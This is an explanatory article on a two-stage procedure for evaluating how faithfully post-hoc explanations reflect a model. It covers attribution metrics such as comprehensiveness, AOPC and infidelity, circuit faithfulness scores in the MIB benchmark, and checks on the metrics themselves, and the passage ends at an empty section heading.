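# Staged evaluation of faithfulness in post-hoc interpretability methods

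## What faithfulness is and why it is assessed in two stages

The more powerful machine-learning models compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers that no person can read as reasons. Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to explain such a model after training, without changing how it works. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model does. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to use a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree, where a person can follow the branching questions from the root to the prediction. A large neural network has no path that a person can follow in this way, so a separate procedure has to supply the explanation, and that explanation can be wrong about the model.

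Simple models do not avoid the problem entirely. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must also be checked. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on other words when it processes a given word. Researchers first took these weights for built-in explanations and later found reasons to doubt them.

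### Two kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. Two widely used attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory. Suppose a classifier labels this film review positive: "A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending wonderful." An attribution might give "superb" 0.5, "wonderful" 0.4, "slow" −0.2, and the remaining words roughly zero. To test the attribution, an evaluator can delete "superb" and see whether the classifier's confidence falls.

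A circuit is a subset of a model's internal components and connections that researchers claim produces the model's behaviour on some task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) takes as its main case a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The task is to continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right next word is "Mary". To test the circuit by ablation, the evaluator runs the model on the sentence but replaces the activations outside the circuit with uninformative ones, such as those from a similar sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. If the circuit does produce the behaviour, the model should still prefer "Mary" to "John" by about the same margin.

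An attribution method produces a new explanation for every input, so a bad score on one input counts against the explanation of that input. A circuit, however, stays the same across prompts, so a bad score on one prompt counts against a claim about the whole task.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call the power to convince plausibility, and they think confusing it with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Training a text generator on explanations written by people is an easy way to produce such explanations. The generator learns to sound like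 a person giving reasons, but nothing in the training ties its output to the model's computation.

An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will do better with this system because highlighted content words signal that the answer is right. But the highlights are random, so users learn nothing about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness.

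The same goes for large language models that explain their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which people often found these self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. The paper also notes that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation, one that correctly shows what led the model astray, which is what a developer needs when trying to find the error.

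A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model, and the explanation has to be able to fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which deals with explanations in ordinary sentences, cites a 2018 finding that some explanation methods give the same output after an experimenter replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which means those methods were not describing the model.

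Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that requiring an explanation to reflect "what the model does" is incompletely specified, because the same explanation can be read as making different claims. If only "superb" is highlighted in the film review, the highlight could mean that the prediction depends on that word, which may be false, since "wonderful" could be enough to produce the same prediction without it. The highlight could also mean that "superb" is enough by itself to produce the prediction, which may be true. Shanklin and colleagues prove that metrics built on different readings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a faithfulness score should be interpreted relative to the metric used.

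### Why faithfulness is a matter of degree

When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the field in 2020, they found researchers treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. The usual paper took an explanation method, constructed a case where the explanation didn't match the model's reasoning, and concluded that the method was not faithful. They thought this was unproductive because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information, so a critic can always find inputs on which the two diverge. If every method fails the yes-or-no test, the test cannot help anyone choose between methods. They asked instead for a graded criterion that would let an evaluator call a method "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

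Rao (2025) states the argument mathematically in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. The model is a function $f$, and the explanation is a simpler function $g$ meant to reproduce its outputs. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes $f$. Rao proves that if $K(g) < K(f) - c$, for a constant $c$ that does not depend on the model, then $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$. Otherwise, $f$ and $g$ would be the same function, and the shorter program for $g$ would also compute $f$, which contradicts the definition of $K(f)$.

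*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models with random outputs, such as chatbots. Suzuki and Wang show that a model that predicts well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short. They treat shortness as a minimum requirement for an explanation meant for people to read.

These theorems apply a little less directly to practice than they appear to. Both concern explanations from which one can compute the model's outputs. A list of word scores for one film review does not allow this, though a circuit comes closer because one can run it to get an answer. The theorems also give no useful estimate of how often a practical explanation method will fail, which is most of what matters to an evaluator. The yes-or-no test does not distinguish a method that goes wrong on one input in a million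 from one that goes wrong on one in five, since both fail.

To tell these two methods apart, one needs a distribution over inputs, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. Rao distinguishes the expected error, which averages the gap between $f$ and $g$ over such a distribution, from the worst-case error, which is the largest gap on any input. The expected error can never exceed the worst-case error, so a guarantee about the worst case also applies to the average. However, a method with a low expected error can still have a large error on some inputs. An evaluator cannot test every possible film review, so they usually have to work with a sample, and can examine both the average error and the largest errors in it.

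The choice of distribution can even change which method scores best. Dasgupta and colleagues used Adult, a standard set of census records on which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They kept the model the same and split the test records into two populations, so that one income class was common in population A and the other in population B. In each population they measured consistency, the chance that two records with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Of the four methods, Anchors, which explains a prediction by a rule that covers similar cases, scored highest in population A, at 0.934. SHAP, with its values coarsened so that explanations would repeat, scored highest in population B, at 0.885.

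Jacovi and Goldberg suggest looking for degrees of faithfulness across models and tasks, and across the input space. A method might be good enough for classifying sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or trustworthy in one neighbourhood of inputs but not elsewhere. A mean score for each method on a given task helps compare tasks but not inputs, because it averages over the inputs.

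### Two averages

The word "average" does two jobs in this literature, and confusing them leads to real mistakes. Many metrics make several comparisons on one input. An evaluator might delete the top word from a review, then the top two, then the top three, and record the change in the model's output each time. Averaging these changes gives a per-sample score, the faithfulness of one explanation on one input. Averaging the per-sample scores over a test set gives the mean faithfulness of the method. If $a_{ij}$ is the result of comparison $j$ on input $i$, with $m$ comparisons per input and $n$ inputs, then

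$$s_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{ij}, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the per-sample score and $\bar{s}$ the mean faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, follows just this pattern: its scores average over the number of words kept or removed, and then over the instances in the dataset.

The inner step varies more than the formula suggests. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight metrics in a common form. Most take a mean over comparisons, but one takes a correlation, and some make only one comparison per input. In the consistency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues, the inner average runs over other inputs that received the same explanation, without any perturbation. For circuits there is often one comparison per prompt, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a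 circuit's faithfulness as the expected value of that comparison over the task's examples. All of these measures first compute a number for each input, then average over inputs.

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 images with 50 perturbations each. This gives 5,000 comparisons but only 100 per-sample scores $s_i$. Using 500 perturbations per image would make each score steadier but would add no information about other images. Pooling the 5,000 comparisons and inspecting the worst 5% would mix unlucky perturbations of well-explained images with images whose explanations are bad throughout. The evaluator should therefore use the $s_i$ to study how a method's quality varies from input to input.

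The mean discards this variation. If one method scores 0.70 on each of ten inputs, and another scores 0.77 on nine of them and 0.07 on the tenth, both have a mean of 0.70. Something similar happens with circuits. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) study circuits that do well over a population of prompts but whose scores vary sharply from one prompt to another. They argue that the extreme scores come mostly from how the metric is defined and that the circuits themselves are sound. They may be right, but the mean alone would not have shown that there were extreme scores to explain.

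### The procedure in outline

The two-stage procedure starts with a trained model, a set of candidate explanation methods, a faithfulness metric that has passed its own checks, and a test sample from the inputs on which people will rely on the explanations. The evaluator also sets a threshold in advance for the mean faithfulness a method must reach. Every method explains every input in the sample, and the evaluator scores each explanation with the metric. In the first stage, the evaluator averages each method's scores and discards the methods whose mean falls below the threshold, on the view that the details of a method's failures matter little when it does badly overall. In the second stage, the evaluator examines the spread of each remaining method's individual scores, their tail (the worst-scoring share of inputs, say the lowest 5%) and the failure rate (the share of inputs that score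 below a stated minimum). The final report gives the mean for every candidate, including the discarded ones, and the spread, tail and failure rate for each remaining method, along with the metric, the threshold and the source of the test sample.

This sequence combines steps that researchers already use separately, and is not a named standard. Comparing methods by their means is routine. For example, the experiments in *CASE* (2025) remove the 5% of each image that a method marks as most important, record the drop in the classifier's confidence, and compare the mean drops of different methods with a paired t-test over the same images. Researchers have also used a cut-off on the mean. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic, starts its search for a circuit with 100 connections and adds 20 at a time until mean faithfulness is between 99% and 101%.

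Some evaluations also report failure rates. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), for example, measures how often SHAP and LIME violate a faithfulness condition, averaged over test inputs and over a collection of similarly accurate models. On Californian house-price data, both methods have a violation rate of 6%, so that rate alone does not distinguish them, but their average rank-correlation scores are 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine-quality data, the violation rates are 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME.

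*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends using inexpensive faithfulness measures to rule out bad set-ups before running expensive studies of whether explanations are useful. Its later stage therefore measures usefulness rather than faithfulness, and usually needs human participants or a simulation of them. A further step is to require a good mean faithfulness score and then examine the individual scores behind it. The case for this step rests on argument and on evidence that a good average can include bad individual scores, not on a trial comparing the whole procedure with alternatives.

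## How the faithfulness of one explanation is scored

Both stages of the procedure use per-sample scores, which researchers compute in many ways. To score an attribution, the evaluator usually changes the input, runs the model again, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right.

Let $x$ be the input and $p(x)$ the probability that the model gives to its own answer on $x$. The evaluator keeps that answer fixed when the input changes. If the classifier labels the film review positive, $p$ remains the probability of "positive" even for a shortened review that the classifier would label negative. Let $R$ be the set of words or pixels that the explanation marks as important. Then $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with $R$ removed, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only $R$ kept.

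An evaluator can delete a word from a review, but can "remove" a pixel only by replacing its value, because a pixel must have one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common reference values for an absent feature, including zeros, the average over the data, a value from a training example, and a blurred copy of the image. The choice generally changes $p(x^{\setminus R})$, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same reference value.

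### Removing or keeping the important words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models whose predictions come with supporting snippets of text, defined two widely used scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x^{R}).$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better because the model should lose confidence when the evidence it used is removed. Lower sufficiency is better because the model should stay about as confident when it is given only that evidence. Because of the name, people do mistake higher sufficiency for a better score.

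Suppose the model gives the film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.3 when the evaluator deletes the top-ranked word, "superb", and to 0.8 when the review consists of "superb" alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the explanation does well on both. If "wonderful" had kept the probability at 0.85 after the deletion, comprehensiveness would have been only 0.05, and sufficiency would still have been 0.1.

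An attribution ranks all the words but does not set how many count as important. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average each score over several cut-offs, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of tokens each percentage selects depends on the length of the text. The top 1% is about eight tokens in ERASER's film reviews, which average 774 tokens, but less than one token in its shortest dataset, which averages 16 tokens per example.

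In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) keep the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency but record only whether the predicted label changes. Comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the top words changes the label and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is 1 if the top words alone preserve the label and 0 otherwise. They average each score over the cut-offs for each input, and then over inputs. With two classes, the film review scores 1 on both, because the label changes to "negative" at 0.3 and stays "positive" at 0.8. Higher is better for both scores here, including sufficiency. The drawback is that a fall from 0.9 to 0.51 is scored the same as no fall, because the label stays the same.

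Sun and colleagues also remove the same number of tokens for every kind of explanation, because differences in length can distort any removal test. They compare explanations that highlight single words with explanations that highlight pairs of phrases. The top-ranked pair of phrases contains more tokens than the top-ranked word, so removing it would usually do more damage even if the explanation were no better.

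Dasgupta and colleagues define "sufficiency" differently again. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that the photograph contains a zebra. Sufficiency is then the probability that another photograph containing a zebra, drawn from the test distribution, also gets the label "savannah". The evaluator doesn't perturb any inputs, and higher scores are better. A sufficiency of 0.1 is therefore very good under ERASER's definition and very poor under the other two.

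### Removing features step by step

A score can also use the whole ranking, removing features one batch at a time and following the probability as it falls. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) does this for images, and comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). In the main experiments, the evaluator divides the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranks the squares by their attributions, and overwrites them with random pixels, most important first. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ top-ranked squares and $L$ the number of steps. For one image,

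$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[\,p(x) - p(x^{\setminus S_k})\,\right],$$

where the evaluator averages each term over several random replacements. Higher is better, since a good ranking makes the probability drop early.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and goes to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 over four steps. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and AOPC is their mean, 0.58. A poor ranking of the same squares might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which ends at the same probability but has an AOPC of only 0.24.

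The same paper proposes also removing the squares in reverse order, least important first, and measuring the gap between the two curves. If the ranking were random, both curves would have the same expected height and the expected gap would be zero, so a positive gap means the ranking carries some information about the model. AOPC alone has no such reference value, because replacing any square with random pixels usually lowers the probability.

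Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a deletion score and an insertion score. For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels in order of importance and plots the probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. If $t_k$ is the fraction removed after step $k$, the trapezoidal rule gives

$$\text{deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{L}(t_k - t_{k-1})\,\frac{p(x^{\setminus S_{k-1}}) + p(x^{\setminus S_k})}{2}.$$

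A lower score is better. If each of the four steps above removes a quarter of the image, the good ranking has an area of 0.275 and the poor one 0.70. For insertion, the evaluator starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, most important first. The score is again the area under the curve, but a higher score is better because a good ranking should bring the probability back quickly.

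Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image because pixels restored to a plain canvas leave sharp edges, and the classifier may label an oval patch of them a balloon. Blurring mostly avoids this. In the deletion test, they replace pixels with a constant value because blurring a small region removes too little, and a good classifier can fill in the detail from the surroundings. The two tests therefore run the model on different kinds of images, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that sharply focused maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion.

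AOPC and the deletion area give nearly the same information about a single image. Shanklin and colleagues point out that scoring the fall in probability instead of its level replaces the deletion area with $p(x)$ minus that area, which ranks explanations of one image in the same order. The rankings can differ across images because $p(x)$ varies. A deletion area of 0.3 requires a steep drop in probability if the model starts at 0.95, but can occur with hardly any drop if it starts at 0.4. Because the second stage compares inputs, an evaluator who uses the deletion area there would do better to subtract it from $p(x)$.

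### Testing the numbers themselves

The scores so far use only the order of the attributions, or the set at the top. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduces a score that uses their values. The evaluator draws a perturbation $I$ at random, subtracts it from the input, and compares the fall in the output with the fall that the attributions predict:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - \left[p(x) - p(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right].$$

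Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the predicted fall, which is the sum of each attribution times the change to its feature. For text, if a word is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the predicted fall is the sum of the deleted words' attributions. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was right.

The attribution from the film review gives 0.5 to "superb", 0.4 to "wonderful" and −0.2 to "slow". The evaluator can delete these words one at a time and square the difference between each word's attribution and the drop in probability. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.6, so the squared error is (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01. If deleting "wonderful" lowers it by 0.3, the squared error is again 0.01. If deleting "slow" raises it by 0.05, the squared error is (−0.2 + 0.05)² = 0.0225. The infidelity is the mean of the three squared errors,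 about 0.014.

Multiplying all the attributions by ten keeps their ranking the same, so comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC and the two areas do not change. Infidelity, however, rises to about 12.3. This is a defect of the explanation only if someone will read the attributions as amounts, rather than just as a ranking.

The paper shows that many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity, each under its own distribution of perturbations, so an evaluator's choice of distribution can favour one method from the start.

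### What the scores have in common

In the common form that Shanklin and colleagues use, a faithfulness score consists of a distribution $\nu$ over comparisons, a rule $\ell$ for judging the model's response in each comparison, and a rule $\mathcal{A}$ for combining the judgements:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right],$$

where $e$ is the explanation and $\omega$ is one comparison. They reverse the sign of scores such as infidelity, so that larger always means more faithful.

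Comprehensiveness and AOPC both measure the model's response by the fall in probability. They differ only in that comprehensiveness uses one removal and AOPC uses a series. Sufficiency also uses the fall in probability, but on an input that keeps the important features, so a large fall counts against the explanation.

Two of the scores are for numerical data such as loan applications. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top-ranked features and averages the absolute change in the model's output. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds noise to the remaining features instead, which should change the output little if the explanation is faithful. Because PGI uses the absolute change, if noise on a top-ranked feature such as income raises the predicted probability by 0.2, this counts in the explanation's favour, whereas a score based on the fall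 in probability would count it against.

Faithfulness correlation combines comparisons using a correlation instead of a mean. The evaluator replaces random, equally sized sets of features and computes the Pearson correlation, across these sets, between the fall in the output and the sum of the set's attributions. The score depends on the relative sizes of the attributions, but multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged.

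| Score | Comparisons on one input | How each is judged | How they are combined | Better | Range if $p$ is a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Important features removed | Fall in $p$ | Single value, or mean over cut-offs | Higher | −1 to 1 |
| Sufficiency | Only important features kept | Fall in $p$ | Single value, or mean over cut-offs | Lower | −1 to 1 |
| AOPC | Top-ranked regions overwritten in steps | Fall in $p$ | Mean | Higher | −1 to 1 |
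| Deletion | Top-ranked pixels removed in steps | Level of $p$ | Weighted mean | Lower | 0 to 1 |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored in steps | Level of $p$ | Weighted mean | Higher | 0 to 1 |
| PGI | Noise on top-ranked features | Absolute change in $p$ | Mean | Higher | 0 to 1 |
| PGU | Noise on the other features | Absolute change in $p$ | Mean | Lower | 0 to 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Fall in $p$, paired with summed attributions | Correlation | Higher | −1 to 1 |
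| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared error of the predicted fall | Mean | Lower | 0 upwards, no limit |

Shanklin and colleagues also apply this form to a procedure that has no explicit faithfulness score. American law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed taking the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, dividing it among the factors in the application, and reporting the few factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this procedure ranks the possible notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation in which the comparisons replace groups of factors with the reference applicant's values. Choosing a reference applicant therefore determines the comparisons, and a different choice could change which reasons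 the rejected applicant receives.

### Scoring a circuit

The formal definition of the common form covers only tests that change the input and leave the model unchanged. This excludes circuit tests, which overwrite activations inside the model, though the evaluator still has to choose comparisons, judge them and combine them. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets out a standard way of doing this.

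MIB's version of the ablation test replaces activations outside the circuit with activations from an altered copy of the prompt. In the altered copy of the sentence about John and Mary, Bob buys the flowers. This copy doesn't indicate whether John or Mary should receive them, so any remaining preference for "Mary" has to come through the circuit.

Researchers can also ablate with averages or constants. Mueller and colleagues cite an argument for using activations from a real prompt instead, so that the model works only with values it would actually produce. They add that the altered prompt partly defines the task. If the evaluator replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to explain why the model prefers the right name to a random one, but not how it produces a name at all.

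The evaluator measures the preference as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word, before conversion to a probability. A difference of 4 means that the model assigns "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John", and a difference of 3 means about 20 times.

A raw logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing what the full model achieves, so Mueller and colleagues normalise it. Let $d(C)$ be the logit difference with only the circuit intact, $d(N)$ that of the full model, and $d(\varnothing)$ that of the empty circuit, where the evaluator has ablated everything. Then

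$$F(C) = \frac{d(C) - d(\varnothing)}{d(N) - d(\varnothing)}.$$

The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit being scored, then $F = 3/4 = 0.75$, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the full model's preference.

A higher $F$ is not always better, because a circuit can do the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. If the circuit leaves out components that push the full model towards "John", its difference might be 6, and $F$ would be 1.5. A circuit that prefers the wrong name, with a difference of −1, has an $F$ of −0.25.

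### The two measures in MIB

Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want the components that help the model do the task, and for them a circuit with $F = 1.5$ is a success. Others want everything that affects the behaviour, including components that hurt performance, and for them it is as far off as a circuit with $F = 0.5$. MIB has a measure for each aim, and both take in circuits of many sizes so that the result does not hang on one arbitrary cut-off. If $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, then

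$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(C_k)\right| dk.$$

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. If a method's circuits have $F = 1.5$ over half the range of sizes and $F = 0.5$ over the other half, its CPR is 1, the same as the full model's, but its CMD is 0.5.

In practice the evaluator measures $F$ at ten sizes, with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections, and applies the trapezoidal rule. At 100%, $F$ is 1 by definition because this is the full model, so teams in the public competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) had to supply only the other nine.

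These sizes are very unevenly spaced, so the measures give more weight to large circuits. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuit with half the connections has a weight of 0.4, while all the circuits with 5% or less have a combined weight of under 0.08. The spacing also explains why random circuits score about 0.25 for CPR and 0.75 for CMD in most of MIB's tests. A method gets those scores if its circuits recover nothing at any size up to one half and everything at full size. For small circuits, $F$ at those sizes is more informative than CPR or CMD.

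The CPR and CMD published for a method can come from different circuits. On the task with John and Mary, a method called EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 in Gemma-2, a language model from Google. No single series of circuits could produce both values, because $F$ can never exceed $1 + |1 - F|$, and so CPR can never exceed 1 + CMD. Mueller and colleagues explain that they build the circuits for CPR from the connections with the highest importance scores, and the circuits for CMD from those with the largest absolute scores, whether positive or negative.

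When scores are averaged over prompts also matters for staged evaluation. MIB defines $F$ for a circuit on a whole task, not for each prompt, so the averaging happens before the integration over sizes and before CMD takes an absolute value. If a circuit overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots by the same amount on the other half, $F$ can be exactly 1 and the contribution to CMD exactly 0.

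The formula does not specify whether the evaluator averages the logit differences and divides once, or divides for each prompt and averages the ratios. For example, if the full model has differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, the circuit has 3 and 2, and the empty circuit has 0 on both, dividing once gives $F = 1$ and averaging the ratios gives about 1.4. Either way, CPR and CMD are single numbers for a method on a task. They can serve for screening, but the second stage needs the logit differences for each prompt, so the evaluator has to save them.

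### Bounded and unbounded scores

When a score is bounded, meaning it must stay within a fixed range, a good mean limits how many inputs can score badly. Suppose a score runs from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the mean is 0.95. The average shortfall from 1 is then 0.05. Inputs that score 0.5 or less each fall short by at least 0.5, so they can make up at most 10% of the sample. This limit follows from Markov's inequality and holds whatever the shape of the distribution. With a mean of 0.8, the limit rises to 40%.

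If a score is bounded between 0 and 1, changing one input out of 100 can move the mean by at most 0.01. An unbounded score has no such limit, so a few very high values can make up for many low ones. If a circuit has a normalised faithfulness of 0.5 on nine prompts and 5.5 on the tenth, the mean is exactly 1. Infidelity, where lower is better, has a minimum of 0 and no maximum, so a few bad explanations can outweigh many good ones. Among 100 inputs, one with an infidelity of 500 adds 5 to the mean, even if the other 99 explanations are nearly perfect.

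The ranges for attribution scores hold only if $p$ is a probability. If an evaluator uses a logit instead, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, AOPC and the deletion and insertion areas become unbounded. PGI and PGU lose only their upper limit, because a mean of absolute changes cannot fall below 0. Faithfulness correlation stays between −1 and 1 with any output, but it is undefined when either of the paired quantities is constant, for example when no replacement changes the output.

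Even with probabilities, some ranges depend on the input. Comprehensiveness lies between $p(x) - 1$ and $p(x)$, so its maximum is 0.9 for a review on which the model is 90% confident but only 0.55 for one on which it is 55% confident. If the evaluator counts every score below 0.6 as a failure, the explanation of the second review fails no matter how good it is. Dividing comprehensiveness by $p(x)$ gives every input the same maximum of 1. The definition of DeYoung and colleagues does not include this division, so an evaluator who uses it should report it. The score can also be negative, because deleting the supposedly important words sometimes makes the model more confident rather than less.

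Mueller and colleagues call circuit faithfulness a "fuzzy and unbound metric" and deal with this in two ways. For one test, they trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check directly which connections a method finds and score the result from 0 to 1. This is not possible when the true circuit is unknown. On their public leaderboard, they pass each CPR or CMD value through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, before averaging over tasks and models. This keeps one extreme result from dominating the average, since even a CPR of 3.20 becomes 0.96. But it also leaves a gap of only 0.17 between random circuits, whose CPR of 0.25 becomes 0.56, and circuits that match the full model at every size, whose CPR of 1 becomes 0.73.

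## Checking the metric before ranking methods

A faithfulness metric that misjudges explanations undermines both stages. In the first stage, it can pass methods that happen to suit the metric and discard better ones. In the second, it can produce a tail of bad scores unrelated to the explanations. Suppose a classifier reacts erratically to grey squares, but only in photographs of snow. If the metric covers pixels with grey squares, every method will get odd scores on snow photographs, and an evaluator who inspects the worst 5% will find snow there and wrongly blame the explanations. Researchers have documented several faults of this kind, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

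### Inputs unlike the training data

Deletion tests run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Setting the important pixels to zero turns them black, which may raise the classifier's confidence that the cat is black. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is also unlike the training images, so a fall in confidence may come from that difference rather than from the lost evidence.

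One solution is to retrain the model on such inputs. ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, retrains the model on what remains, and treats a large drop in accuracy as evidence for the explanation. Many popular methods did no better than random on this test. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace much of that result to negative attributions. ROAR deletes features from the highest attribution down, so pixels that count against the label "kite" stay in the image. If those pixels outline the kite, the retrained model can learn the class from them. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and deleting the rest. When they removed 90% of the features, this gave over 20% higher accuracy than ROAR, which suggests that the explanations had found useful features. But the retrained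 model is not quite the same as the one being explained, and its accuracy is measured over a whole dataset, so retraining suits the first stage better than the second.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a single copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing. Every explanation method shares this copy, so it cannot learn any one method's pattern of deletions. To score an explanation, the evaluator deletes a random selection of the features it marks as important, but never more than the copy saw missing during fine-tuning. If the input has $N$ features and the explanation marks $s$ of them, the number deleted is

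$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta N),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of marked features the evaluator would like to delete and $\beta$ is the largest share of the input deleted in fine-tuning. With 1,000 image patches, 300 of them marked, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the evaluator deletes 100 patches instead of 150.

Zheng and colleagues tested their metric, F-Fidelity, on explanations whose correct ranking they already knew. They added noise to an attribution method's output at levels from 0% to 100% and checked whether the metric ranked the cleaner versions higher. For the test that deletes important features, a correlation of −1 means the correct order and +1 means the reverse. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with heatmaps from a method called GradCAM, plain deletion on the original model scored 0.81 and ROAR scored 0.99, so both nearly reversed the order. F-Fidelity scored −0.60,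 much closer to the correct order. On short sentiment texts, plain deletion scored −1.00. Because the fault can be severe on one dataset and absent on another, evaluators have to check for it on their own data.

Zhu and colleagues leave the model alone and repair the images. Their metric, FUD, fills the gaps with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. The generator holds the pixels the attribution ranks highest fixed and starts the rest as noise. In the later steps it moves the unfinished picture $x_t$ in the direction

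$$\nabla_{x_t} \log P(x_t) - \nabla_{x_t} \log P(y \mid x_t).$$

The first term makes the picture more realistic. The second term pushes it away from the class $y$ being explained, so that the generator does not fill the gap with a new cat. The evaluator keeps fewer and fewer of the original pixels and tracks the classifier's confidence in $y$. With a good attribution, the confidence stays high for longer.

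An automatic detector had more trouble telling these pictures from ordinary photographs. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the detector's score was 0.69 for FUD and 0.90 for standard insertion and deletion, where 0.5 means guessing. Confidence also fell more steadily as features were removed. But realistic pictures and smooth curves do not show that a metric ranks explanations correctly, since a random ranking can also produce a smooth curve. The second term also lowers the confidence that the evaluator is measuring. Cai and colleagues object more generally that using a generative model takes away precise control over what changes in the input. F-Fidelity has better evidence because it recovered a known order. FUD has the advantage of testing the original model, but it is slow, taking a few seconds per image for each masking step.

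### Scores with different limits

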